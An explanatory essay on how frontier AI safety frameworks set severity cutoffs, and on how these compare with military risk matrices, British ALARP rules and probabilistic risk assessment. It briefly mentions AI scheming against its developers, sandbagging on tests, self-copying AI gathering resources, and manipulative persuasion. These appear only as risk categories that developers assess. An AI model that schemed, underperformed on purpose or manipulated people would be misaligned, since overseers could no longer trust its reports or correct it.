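# Severity cutoffs in frontier AI safety frameworks and the frequent harms they leave out

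## What a severity cutoff is and how harm is counted

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its most capable models. The developer names the dangers it will test for, the test results that would call for stronger protection, and the steps it will take if a model reaches them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of these policies concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and AI systems that act on their own. They are like a ski resort's avalanche plan, which lists the slopes to watch and the snow readings that will close them but leaves out sprained ankles, although these are far more common than avalanches.

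A severity cutoff is a minimum size of harm below which a policy does not apply. It may be a number of deaths, a sum of money, or only a word such as "catastrophic". The excess on a home insurance policy (a deductible, in American usage) is a familiar example. If the excess is £500 on each claim, the insurer pays £100 of a single £600 loss but nothing towards twenty separate £400 losses, which total £8,000. Many AI safety frameworks deliberately leave the same kind of gap. Whether a cutoff makes sense for AI depends on how bad the rare events could be and on who, if anyone, deals with the smaller, more frequent harms.

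### Hazard, risk and expected harm

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses definitions that were standard in safety engineering long before AI companies needed them. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. If a shopper slips on a wet supermarket floor and breaks a hip, the wet floor is the hazard and the broken hip is the harm. Severity is how bad the injury is, and frequency is how often people fall. A puddle by the entrance is a bigger risk than the same puddle in a locked storeroom because more people cross it.

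Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, or by the number of times it happens in a period. If one visit in 100,000 to a shop ends in a broken hip and the shop has 500,000 visits a year, the manager should expect an average of five broken hips a year, with three in some years and eight in others.

The engineers' definition of a hazard includes no minimum size. Feakins and colleagues use the example of goal misspecification, where a system's training target only roughly matches what its builders wanted. They ask whether this flaw becomes a hazardous event only once it threatens billions of dollars of damage, and who decides.

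What counts as harm matters for safety cases, which several AI developers have borrowed from industries such as nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A fairground operator might argue that a ride is safe for people above a certain height in winds below a certain speed, and attach load tests and inspection records as evidence. This argument is sound only if the operator has adequately defined what would count as unsafe.

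### Four choices inside a cutoff

Developers use a severity cutoff early on, to decide which risks a framework will cover. A developer begins with a threat model, which describes how something a model can do could lead to people getting hurt. If the worst plausible outcome falls short of the cutoff, the developer leaves that risk out of the framework. If the outcome meets the cutoff and the risk meets the policy's other criteria, the developer sets a capability threshold, a level of model ability that requires stronger safeguards, and tests new models against it. These tests measure abilities, so nobody needs to forecast a death toll for each release. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the risks that meet the criteria are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

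Anyone who writes a cutoff makes four choices, sometimes without stating them. One is which harms to count. Deaths are the easiest to count, and most drafters add serious injuries and financial losses. Some definitions include more. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body to which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI belong, quotes the US emergency agency FEMA, whose definition of a catastrophic incident includes damage to national morale and government functions. This choice can decide whether a harm counts at all. A fake nude photograph of a teacher kills nobody and may cause no recorded financial loss, so a policy that counts only deaths and dollars could put the total harm from a million such photographs at zero.

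There is also no agreed amount of harm that counts as "severe" or "catastrophic". Britain's National Risk Register, which the Forum also cites, reserves "catastrophic" for more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to work covertly against its developers. The company gave the reviewers no definition of "severe harm", so they had to write one. They found a New York law that sets its threshold at death or severe injury to more than 50 people, and a British government scale whose "severe" band runs from 101 to 1,000 deaths, with thousands of casualties. They settled on more than 100 deaths, thousands of casualties or over a billion in economic impact. An accident that maimed 500 people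 and killed none would meet New York's threshold but fall short of the reviewers' thresholds for deaths and casualties.

Both of those official definitions also count harm per incident. Under this rule, a fire that kills 60 hospital patients counts as 60 deaths, but 60 unconnected drug errors that each kill one patient count as 60 separate incidents with one death each. A definition could instead total the deaths in a year or over the working life of one model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm without specifying whether to count it per incident, per year or per model, so a reader cannot tell whether several thousand separate deaths would qualify.

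The last choice is how much the model must have contributed to the harm. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) counted only devastation that a model directly causes and that "wouldn't have occurred without it". Suppose a terrorist group with a trained chemist uses a chatbot to save two months of work on an attack. The group might have succeeded without the chatbot, so the attack might not count under Anthropic's policy. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for meeting legal duties, the model need only "materially contribute", and saving two months might well be enough.

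Any test of this kind also needs a baseline, because "without it" can mean without this model or without any recent AI. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for what a release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a developer who looks only at this addition can miss "risk creep". If each new model raised the chance of some attack by 5% over the last one, and developers objected only to a rise of 10%, no model would ever fail the test, yet after ten models the chance would be 63% higher. A developer measuring from a fixed date would object at the second model. The Forum argues against fixed dates because they hold back a careful company while its rivals carry on, and because risks also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

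### Three hazards and one cutoff

Suppose a policy covers only events that kill at least 1,000 people. Hazard A has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 5,000 people, which is 5 expected deaths a year. Hazard B kills 200 people a year, one at a time. The policy covers A but not B, although B causes forty times as many expected deaths. Over a decade, B will kill about 2,000 people, and there is a 99% chance that A will not happen.

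If these were the only two hazards, the policy would address only 5 of the 205 expected deaths a year, and the cutoff would be hard to defend as a way of finding the largest risk. The comparison changes if there is also a hazard C with a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing a million people, which adds 10,000 expected deaths a year.

| Hazard | How often | Deaths each time | Expected deaths a year | Cutoff of 1,000 deaths per event |
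|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000 chance a year | 5,000 | 5 | Kept |
| B | 200 times a year | 1 | 200 | Dropped |
| C | 1 in 100 chance a year | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | Kept |

The same rule now covers 98% of the expected deaths, but it still drops B and keeps A, the smallest risk in the table. A cutoff of 100 expected deaths a year would drop A and keep B and C.

A severity cutoff therefore captures the largest risk when the worst events are both enormous and likely enough, and the argument for a cutoff depends mostly on how likely they are. C, which kills a million people, outranks B's 200 expected deaths a year whenever its yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000. If C's chance is 1 in 100, it comes to 10,000 expected deaths a year, 50 times as many as B. If its chance is 1 in 100,000, it comes to 10, a twentieth of B. There is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the right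 figure. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and that where developers do have numbers, these often come from consulting experts rather than from historical data.

The cutoff does not include a probability. To exclude far-fetched disasters, developers add a test of plausibility. The Forum asks for a "credible pathway" to extreme harm, and an unlikely pathway can still be credible. The test gives a yes or no answer, not the number needed to rank harms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 0% on a criterion for expressing risk tolerance as a severity figure multiplied by a probability figure, because the company gave no quantitative probability for any specific risk. Bengio and colleagues find that frameworks across the field typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation and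 nuclear power. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates both severity and probability for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the risk tiers in that document describe abilities.

Developers have another reason for treating A and C separately that does not depend on multiplication. The Forum points to harms that arrive all at once or that nobody can reverse. B gives a warning roughly every other day, so investigators can trace the first few deaths to a cause and the company can fix it in time to prevent the rest. C comes without such warnings, so any precaution has to be in place beforehand. This is a good argument for a special policy on sudden disasters, but not for having no policy on B, since a warning saves lives only if someone collects the reports and has the authority to act on them.

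### From the first company policies to Seoul

The practice is recent. Anthropic announced its policy on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals, a research group now called METR, with originating the approach. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week later, says a developer should state what level of AI ability it can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which it would stop scaling up or deploying until those protections improved. METR's examples were AI that helps with biological weapons and AI that copies itself and gathers resources, and it attached no death toll to either. Anthropic's definition of catastrophe did include numbers, with thousands of deaths as an example. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which gave a dollar figure but described deaths only as "many individuals".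 Both companies have since rewritten their policies, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. It would also set thresholds at which it would judge a severe risk intolerable unless reduced, explain how it had chosen them, and give examples. If it could not keep a risk below its threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model.

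The commitments were voluntary and give no figure for "severe". Companies may define a threshold by a model's abilities, an estimate of risk, a set of safeguards or the setting in which a model is used, provided that someone can assess whether a model has crossed it. In the preamble, the signatories promise to prioritise research on wider social harms, without setting thresholds for them. The UK government reported that 27 nations at the same summit agreed to develop their own shared risk thresholds. Four more companies later joined the original sixteen, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve that had published a framework.

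The Seoul text therefore called for policies on severe risks but did not forbid broader ones. Bengio and colleagues note that a minority of frameworks also cover discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation, while unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery get less emphasis.

### Three meanings of "out of scope"

When a harm falls outside a framework, it may be that nobody checks for it, that someone else checks for it under a separate process, or that someone assesses and records it but has no power to block the model's release. A reader cannot tell from the framework alone which of these is true.

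In AI, the worst case is that nobody assesses the harm at all. This is also the hardest case to confirm from outside, because a company's framework may leave out a harm such as intimate imagery while a large team works on it elsewhere in the company.

Developers usually say that another policy covers what the framework leaves out. OpenAI states in a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework* that its wider safety work addresses many harms below the cutoff. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI dropped manipulation from the framework, the company said it would handle the risk through its terms of service, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and monitoring of how people use released models. The framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards ready before it releases a model that crosses a threshold, whereas terms of service bind users and monitoring starts only after release.

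Finally, a company can study a harm without letting the results delay a release. OpenAI's Research Categories, which include nuclear and radiological threats and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), come close to this. OpenAI believes that these areas could lead to severe harm, but it keeps them off the main list because some need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously, and others matter mainly because they could undermine existing safeguards. The company promises to develop threat models and better measurements, and to share summaries where feasible. A worrying result can bring extra requirements. For instance, a model that can carry out long attacks without human direction needs an additional safeguards report, but only if it has already crossed a threshold in one of the main categories. For most of these areas, OpenAI sets no level of ability that would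 by itself delay a release.

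## The US military's risk matrix

The US Department of Defense applies no severity cutoff when handling the dangers of its own equipment. Engineers on a weapons programme list the hazards they can find, from a helicopter crash to a technician's cut hand. They rate each one for severity and probability and look up the combination in a table. Before the programme exposes anyone to a hazard, a designated official must accept the remaining risk.

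The method is known as MIL-STD-882E and was published in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The current version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), incorporates a first change dated 27 September 2023. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a slide presentation from the Pentagon's engineering office, DeLuca and Vega (2024) linked that change to a plan for reducing harm to civilians and reported 62 gaps that a later revision might close. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a local rule from May 2026, still relies on the 2023 table.

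### How a hazard gets its rating

The 2012 text defines four severity categories. A hazard belongs to a category if it could cause any one of the outcomes listed for it, which include degrees of environmental damage.

| Category | Injury or illness | Money lost |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
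| Marginal | At least one lost work day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost work day | Under $100,000 |

Probability has five levels, plus a sixth for eliminated hazards. The main text describes the levels in words, such as "likely to occur often in the life of an item". An appendix adds numbers as non-binding guidance. Severity and probability together give one of four risk levels.

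| Probability | Chance of a mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

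Suppose a truck's tailgate is badly placed, and over the life of each truck there is a 1 in 5 chance that a soldier sprains a wrist on it and misses a day's work. That is a frequent marginal hazard, which the matrix classes as a serious risk. A brake fault with less than a 1 in a million chance of killing the driver is only a medium risk, so it ranks below the tailgate. A fault with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone is a serious risk, the same as the tailgate.

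A single death or a $10 million loss is enough for the military's top severity category. That sum is a hundredth of the $1 billion in California's AI law and less than a ten-thousandth of the "hundreds of billions" in OpenAI's framework. The military matrix also rates smaller losses, placing a $9 million loss in the second-highest category, whereas a loss below an AI framework's cutoff gets no rating. Safety engineers who criticise AI developers' cutoffs are used to tables that have a row for small losses.

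The rating determines who has to accept the risk, and even a low risk needs an identifiable person to accept it. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), the programme manager can accept low and medium risks. A serious risk goes to a program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and a high risk goes to the top acquisition official of the service or of the whole department. That official may accept a high risk if they decide that the military needs the equipment badly enough. A representative of the people who will use the equipment must also formally agree to any serious or high risk.

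### Three hazards in the matrix

The three hazards from the opening example illustrate how the method treats AI harms. Hazard A has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 5,000 people, B kills 200 people a year in separate incidents, and C has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing a million. All three are assumed to come from one AI service with 100 million users and to kill only its users.

All three hazards can kill, so all three are catastrophic. The assessor must then choose an exposure, meaning the thing and the period over which to measure probability. The standard's appendix allows many choices, including the life of one item, flight hours, miles driven and years of service. It also advises programmes to define the size of the fleet.

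The simplest choice is to measure probability across the whole service over one year. A's chance is 1 in 1,000, which is just enough for "occasional". B is practically certain to kill at least one person, so it is "frequent", and C's chance of 1 in 100 makes it "probable". All three probability levels are rated high in the catastrophic column, so a hazard with 5 expected deaths a year gets the same rating and goes to the same official as one with 10,000.

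The ratings change with the exposure. Over a single month, C's chance falls to about 1 in 1,200, which is "remote", so C becomes a serious risk while B stays high. B then outranks C, even though C has fifty times as many expected deaths. For one user over one year, B's chance is 2 in a million and C's is 1 in 10,000, and both are serious risks.

| Hazard | Expected deaths a year | Whole service, one year | Whole service, one month | One user, one year |
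|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | High | Serious | Medium |
| B | 200 | High | High | Serious |
| C | 10,000 | High | Serious | Serious |

The last column also depends on the number of users. If the service grew to 500 million users and B still killed 200 people a year, each user's annual chance of being killed by it would drop to 4 in 10 million. B would then be "improbable" and its rating would fall from serious to medium, even though the number of deaths was the same. An AI company that adopted the matrix without setting the measure of exposure in advance could improve its ratings by changing the denominator.

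### Where matrices go wrong

The matrix's worst defect for AI is that its top category has no upper limit, so a death in a workshop and the deaths of a million people are both catastrophic. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* avoids this in principle by requiring each axis to span every outcome considered possible for the system. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* describes how oil and gas assessors use an enlarged matrix for accidents that could kill tens, hundreds or thousands, after a much longer analysis. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that opposes building superintelligent AI for now, and a former ExxonMobil engineer wrote the essay.) Extra columns for a thousand and a million deaths would at least separate B from C.

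A matrix with more columns could still put hazards in the wrong order. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the best-known critique, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many of the other pairs share a rating, and sometimes the smaller risk gets the higher rating.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example from Cox based on an earlier edition of the military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both leaks count as "frequent", but an ounce is a negligible spill and 10 pounds is at least a marginal one, so the first machine gets a medium rating and the second a high one. Yet the first machine leaks 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. The ranking is wrong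 because the assessor rates the severity of each leak separately and the top frequency level has no upper limit. An assessor could avoid the mistake by treating a week's leakage as one event, but would first have to notice that the leaks should be counted together.

A risk matrix can misrank hazards partly because of its geometry, as the Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. On a graph of probability against severity, hazards with equal expected harm lie on a downward curve, because a hazard that is half as likely has to be twice as bad to match. These curves cut across the matrix's rectangular cells, so a hazard near the bottom corner of a "high" cell can have less expected harm than one near the top corner of the "medium" cell beside it. Redrawing the lines between cells moves these errors but cannot remove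 them all.

Errors are most common when the frequent hazards are mild and the severe ones are rare. Cox found that a matrix can then do worse than choosing at random. Many of the harms in dispute between AI developers and their critics fit this pattern, since they include both common harms to individuals and improbable disasters. A plain matrix may therefore be least reliable for comparing these two kinds of harm, which is what people most want to use it for.

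Assessors need to know the probabilities to use the matrix. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, Leveson argues that nobody can know them for new systems, because records of old equipment are a poor guide to new designs and new ways of using them. The official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, which made it a medium risk. Leveson's team used STPA, a method that works back from possible accidents to the decisions by people and software that could lead to them. The team found realistic and fairly likely routes to every failure that the official assessment had dismissed as improbable. In a second case, a naval vessel went into service based on its official assessment and hit a nuclear submarine within two months, in what sounded like a scenario that STPA had identified.

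Leveson, who developed STPA, calls these cases anecdotal, and two projects cannot show how often official ratings are wrong. They do show that an optimistic guess about frequency can give a severe hazard too low a rating. Leveson complains that rare catastrophes get too little attention, whereas in the fuel example the frequent small leak ranks too low. Both can happen in the same matrix, depending on where its designers set the cutoffs and what the assessors guess.

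For software, the standard initially combines the severity of a possible mishap with the software's degree of control over the equipment, rather than with the mishap's probability. The degree of control ranges from autonomous control to no effect on safety. The result determines how much design review and testing the code needs. The capability thresholds in AI frameworks also leave out probability, but the military's software table still has columns for marginal and negligible harm. Leveson doubts that extra rigour in writing code helps much, because almost all accidents involving software stem from flawed requirements, which careful programming doesn't correct.

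### Tolerable frequencies for large accidents

Krisper would abandon matrices and have assessors estimate ranges of real numbers, run many simulations, and plot the chance of losing more than any given amount. Engineers in hazardous industries have long drawn a similar graph for deaths, called a frequency–fatality (F–N) curve. The horizontal axis is the number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis is F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. A regulator can draw a line across the graph and treat any accident above it as intolerable. Each number of deaths then has its own maximum frequency, so very different accidents don't end up in a single top category.

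Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator of workplace safety, supplied one point for such a line in guidance from 2001. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. To extend that point into a line, someone has to decide how much rarer a larger accident must be. If ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer, the limit is

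F = 0.01 / N

and an accident with 5,000 deaths may happen no more than once in 500,000 years. Hazard A, at once in 1,000 years, is 500 times over this limit. The Netherlands has used a steeper line for hazardous plants, on which ten times the deaths must be a hundred times rarer. With the Dutch slope and the same British point, the limit becomes F = 0.5 / N².

| Hazard | Times over the limit, first line | Times over the limit, steeper line |
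|---|---|---|
| A: 5,000 deaths, once in 1,000 years | 500 | 50,000 |
| B: single deaths, 200 a year | 20,000 | 400 |
| C: a million deaths, once in 100 years | 1,000,000 | 20,000,000,000 |

Neither country meant its line for an AI service with users all over the world, so the table shows only how the method ranks hazards. The first line ranks them in the same order as expected deaths, with C first, then B, then A. The steeper line puts A ahead of B, although A has far fewer expected deaths. B is still 400 times over the limit on that line. Someone who thinks that 5,000 deaths in one day are worse than 5,000 spread over 25 years can express that view by choosing a steeper slope, which others can then dispute.

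The British regulator sorts risks into three bands by each person's chance of dying, rather than judging single deaths by a cutoff like this one. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is intolerable in almost all circumstances. Below about 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable, and the regulator does not usually require further action to reduce it. In between, the risk is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

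The wording comes from British safety law, and its meaning comes largely from a 1949 court case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. An employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a better safeguard would prevent 40 of hazard B's 200 deaths each year for £60 million, or £1.5 million per death prevented. British government appraisals value a prevented death at roughly £2 million, so a company would have to adopt the safeguard. If the safeguard cost £2 billion, or £50 million per death prevented, the company could reasonably refuse. Under this rule, a company cannot stop improving safety just because it has met a numerical limit.

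With 100 million users, B gives each user an average 2 in a million chance of dying in a year. That is slightly above the broadly acceptable level, so the ALARP duty would apply in full. An assessor who looked only at this average could miss an intolerable risk to some users. If all 200 victims came from a vulnerable group of one million users, each member would face a risk of 1 in 5,000, twice the British limit for the public.

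Limits in other industries vary with what people get in return for the risk and whether they chose it. According to MIRI's essay, the highest risk a well-run US refinery routinely accepts from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of one death. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a single mission, and its astronauts know the odds and volunteer. The actual failure rate of crewed launches is nearer 1 in 100, by the essay's estimate. Airline passengers expect much lower risk, and aviation regulators want any failure that would bring down an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

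The same essay places human extinction from AI on an enlarged matrix at a probability of 5–10%, the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts. Its author acknowledges that this is the total risk from a whole field, while a refinery's 1 in 10,000 is the yearly risk from one project, so the two are not directly comparable. A fairer comparison would require the AI companies' own estimates of the risk that remains after their safeguards, but the author knew of no major developer that had published one.

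### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment is the usual way to estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened. Engineers break the accident into steps, estimate the probability of each step and combine the results. If a reactor's cooling pump fails once in 100 years, and the backup fails to start 1 time in 1,000, both will fail together about once in 100,000 years, provided the failures are independent. If a flood could disable both pumps, they would fail together much more often. Aerospace engineers used the approach in the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core.

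*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns the method into a workbook for AI developers, outside evaluators and regulators. The workbook is meant to produce absolute estimates that assessors can compare and add up, whereas NVIDIA and Cohere already use likelihood scores in their frameworks. Assessors begin with a long catalogue of hazards, organised by what a model can do, what it knows, what tools and access it has, and which parts of society it could affect. They take one of these aspects at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for the system, hold the rest constant, and ask what harm becomes possible. This is meant to find hazards that a team would miss if it began with a short list of familiar disasters.

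The assessors then trace, step by step, how each hazard could lead to harm. They use test results and any experience with similar systems to place the harm's likelihood and severity in broad bands, each roughly a factor of ten wide, and record their reasons and assumptions. The workbook combines these estimates into a report card, with totals for the whole system and for particular kinds of risk. Because there is no severity cutoff, frequent small harms can add to the total.

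The bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they allow only rough comparisons. Suppose assessors put a hazard's yearly chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and its death toll between 1,000 and 10,000. The expected deaths are then anywhere from 1 to 100 a year. The hazard ranks below B, at 200, but could be better or worse than A, at 5. Wisakanto and colleagues accept the loss of precision for the sake of breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

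They also acknowledge in their paper that AI fits the original method badly. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators and transformers with known failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network this way. Unlike a generator, an AI system pursuing a goal may also find and exploit a weakness that its designers never considered. Leveson writes that even for conventional machinery, the few scientific evaluations of probabilistic risk assessment have had poor results.

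The company could correct an estimate for hazard B from experience within months if it investigated the deaths. It would learn almost nothing from a year without hazard C, because such a year is 99% likely if C's yearly chance is 1 in 100 and 99.999% likely if it is 1 in 100,000.

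## OpenAI's two definitions of severe harm

OpenAI plans for disasters like hazard C in its *Preparedness Framework*. In the April 2025 version, harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Taken literally, the plurals "thousands" and "hundreds" mean at least 2,000 people or $200 billion. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025), an academic analysis of the document, interprets them as more than 1,000 deaths or $100 billion.

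OpenAI writes that it set a high bar "to ensure that the most severe risks receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". Hospitals keep an operating theatre free for major emergencies for a similar reason, since a crash victim would have to wait if it were booked up with hip replacements. A safety team that handled every complaint about a chatbot might never have time for biological weapons. This is a good reason to give the largest risks their own staff and budget, but it doesn't explain why the bar is at thousands of deaths and not hundreds. OpenAI gives no calculation behind either figure.

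### The wording of 2023 and 2025

The first version, from December 2023, covered "catastrophic risk", which included existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival. In 2025 OpenAI changed "catastrophic" to "severe", replaced "many individuals" with thousands, and left existential risk out of the definition. The dollar figure stayed the same.

An accident that killed 300 people could have met OpenAI's 2023 definition, since most people would call 300 "many", but it falls short of the 2025 one. The new definition is clearer and, for deaths, probably narrower, although "severe" sounds milder than "catastrophic". "Severe" starts at 101 deaths on the British government scale that DeepMind's outside reviewers found.

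### Five criteria for a tracked category

OpenAI tracks a capability (tests for it before each major release) only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework informed this list. Meta's four criteria, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, are nearly the same, but OpenAI added "measurable" and replaced "catastrophic" with "severe". Because a risk has to meet all five criteria, lowering the severity limits to one death or $1,000 would still leave out many frequent harms.

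A harm is plausible if someone can trace a causal pathway to it from what frontier AI can do. This test excludes far-fetched scenarios, but it also excludes real harms that show up only in statistics. For example, clinics with an AI assistant might miss slightly more cancers than other clinics, with no way to tell whether their doctors are out of practice, trust the software too much or see sicker patients. The assistant could be causing deaths every month, but the harm would fail the test because nobody could trace the pathway.

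Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025) that a developer who defends only against threats it can describe in detail will fail against a system smarter than its makers. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a continuing search for "unknown unknowns", catastrophic risks that nobody had yet listed. OpenAI dropped that search in 2025 and now promises to update its categories periodically or when it learns something significant.

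A harm is measurable only if a test of a model's ability closely tracks it. A test of laboratory know-how can do this for biological weapons. Wrong answers, however, come from a lack of ability. A more capable chatbot would be less likely to tell a parent to give a child ten times the right dose of a painkiller, but OpenAI's thresholds apply only when a model becomes more capable. The total harm can still grow. If a new model halves the rate of dosing errors but three times as many parents rely on it, the number of poisoned children rises by half.

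Even with lower limits, OpenAI's definition of "severe" would miss most discrimination. Recruitment software that marks down applicants with foreign names could turn away a million people, yet the economy as a whole might lose almost nothing because other applicants would get the jobs.

An outcome is net new if nobody could have caused it with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI. Ordinary fraud does not qualify, because criminals in 2021 already phoned pensioners and pretended to be their bank. A gang that replaces its callers with AI voices, but steals the same amount from the same number of people at the same cost, has not caused a net new outcome. Under OpenAI's wording, an outcome also qualifies if it was previously impossible at that scale, for that kind of attacker or at that price. The fraud might therefore qualify if AI voices let the gang make ten times as many calls for the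 same money.

The fixed 2021 baseline protects OpenAI from risk creep when it chooses what to track, but OpenAI may relax its safeguard requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The remaining criterion is that the harm is immediate or cannot be remedied. A benefits office whose chatbot wrongly turns claimants away can find the error and pay what it owes, even if some claimants have fallen behind on their rent by then. Hazard B, which causes 200 separate deaths a year, is harder to classify. Each death is immediate and permanent, but the deaths accumulate slowly enough for the company to prevent some of them. OpenAI does not specify whether the criterion applies to each death or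 to the total.

Coggins and colleagues object that a capability can enable severe harm without being measurable, net new, or instantaneous or irremediable. Cigarettes are an example from outside AI, since they kill millions of people a year, but slowly, and have done so for generations. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), however, presents the criteria as a way to choose which risks to prepare for in advance. Mowshowitz partly agrees, saying there is a good case for leaving out a harm if people can deal with it after it starts.

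### What OpenAI removed

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI graded each danger as low, medium, high or critical. It would release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and would develop it further only if it scored high or below. For biological and chemical weapons, medium meant meaningful help for experts. For cyberattacks, it could mean that a model more than doubled an attacker's speed at key tasks.

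In 2025 OpenAI dropped its low and medium levels, explaining that they "were not operationally involved" in its work, and kept only high and critical. High covers abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and critical covers abilities that could open unprecedented ones. Mowshowitz concedes that everyone had agreed to the release of medium-risk models, but regrets the loss of a scale that let outsiders follow a model's progress towards danger.

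Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework now "encourages" the release of models with medium capabilities. They point to o1, which OpenAI released after rating it medium for both persuasion and biological and chemical weapons. The 2023 rules already allowed that release, so dropping the medium label did not loosen them, but it did end the public ratings that this criticism relies on.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported a bigger change: OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken steps to reduce the danger. Mowshowitz considers the old and new rules functionally the same, because the 2023 score also took safeguards into account. OpenAI did change how it checks safeguards. In 2023 it planned to repeat its capability tests on the model with safeguards added, but it later called that approach flawed and chose instead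 to assess how well each safeguard works.

Of the categories OpenAI tracked, persuasion was the closest to a frequent harm. In 2023 OpenAI rated models by the quality of human persuasion they could produce at almost no cost. A model rated medium was about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, and OpenAI compared its effect to hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce". One such article does little damage, so the danger at this level came mostly from producing many of them. A model rated critical could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

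OpenAI gave two reasons for removing the persuasion category. It believes that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on tracing where online content came from, and it judged that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria. It did not say which criterion persuasion failed to meet. The only technical explanation Mowshowitz could find was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He replies that people might be unable to undo the harm, because the AI would have persuaded them not to try.

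Goldman and Kahn collected other reactions. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to individuals such as children. An anonymous safety researcher found OpenAI's decision reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and its dangers are less clear-cut than those of a chemical attack. Persuasion can also do good. In studies at Cornell and MIT, conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

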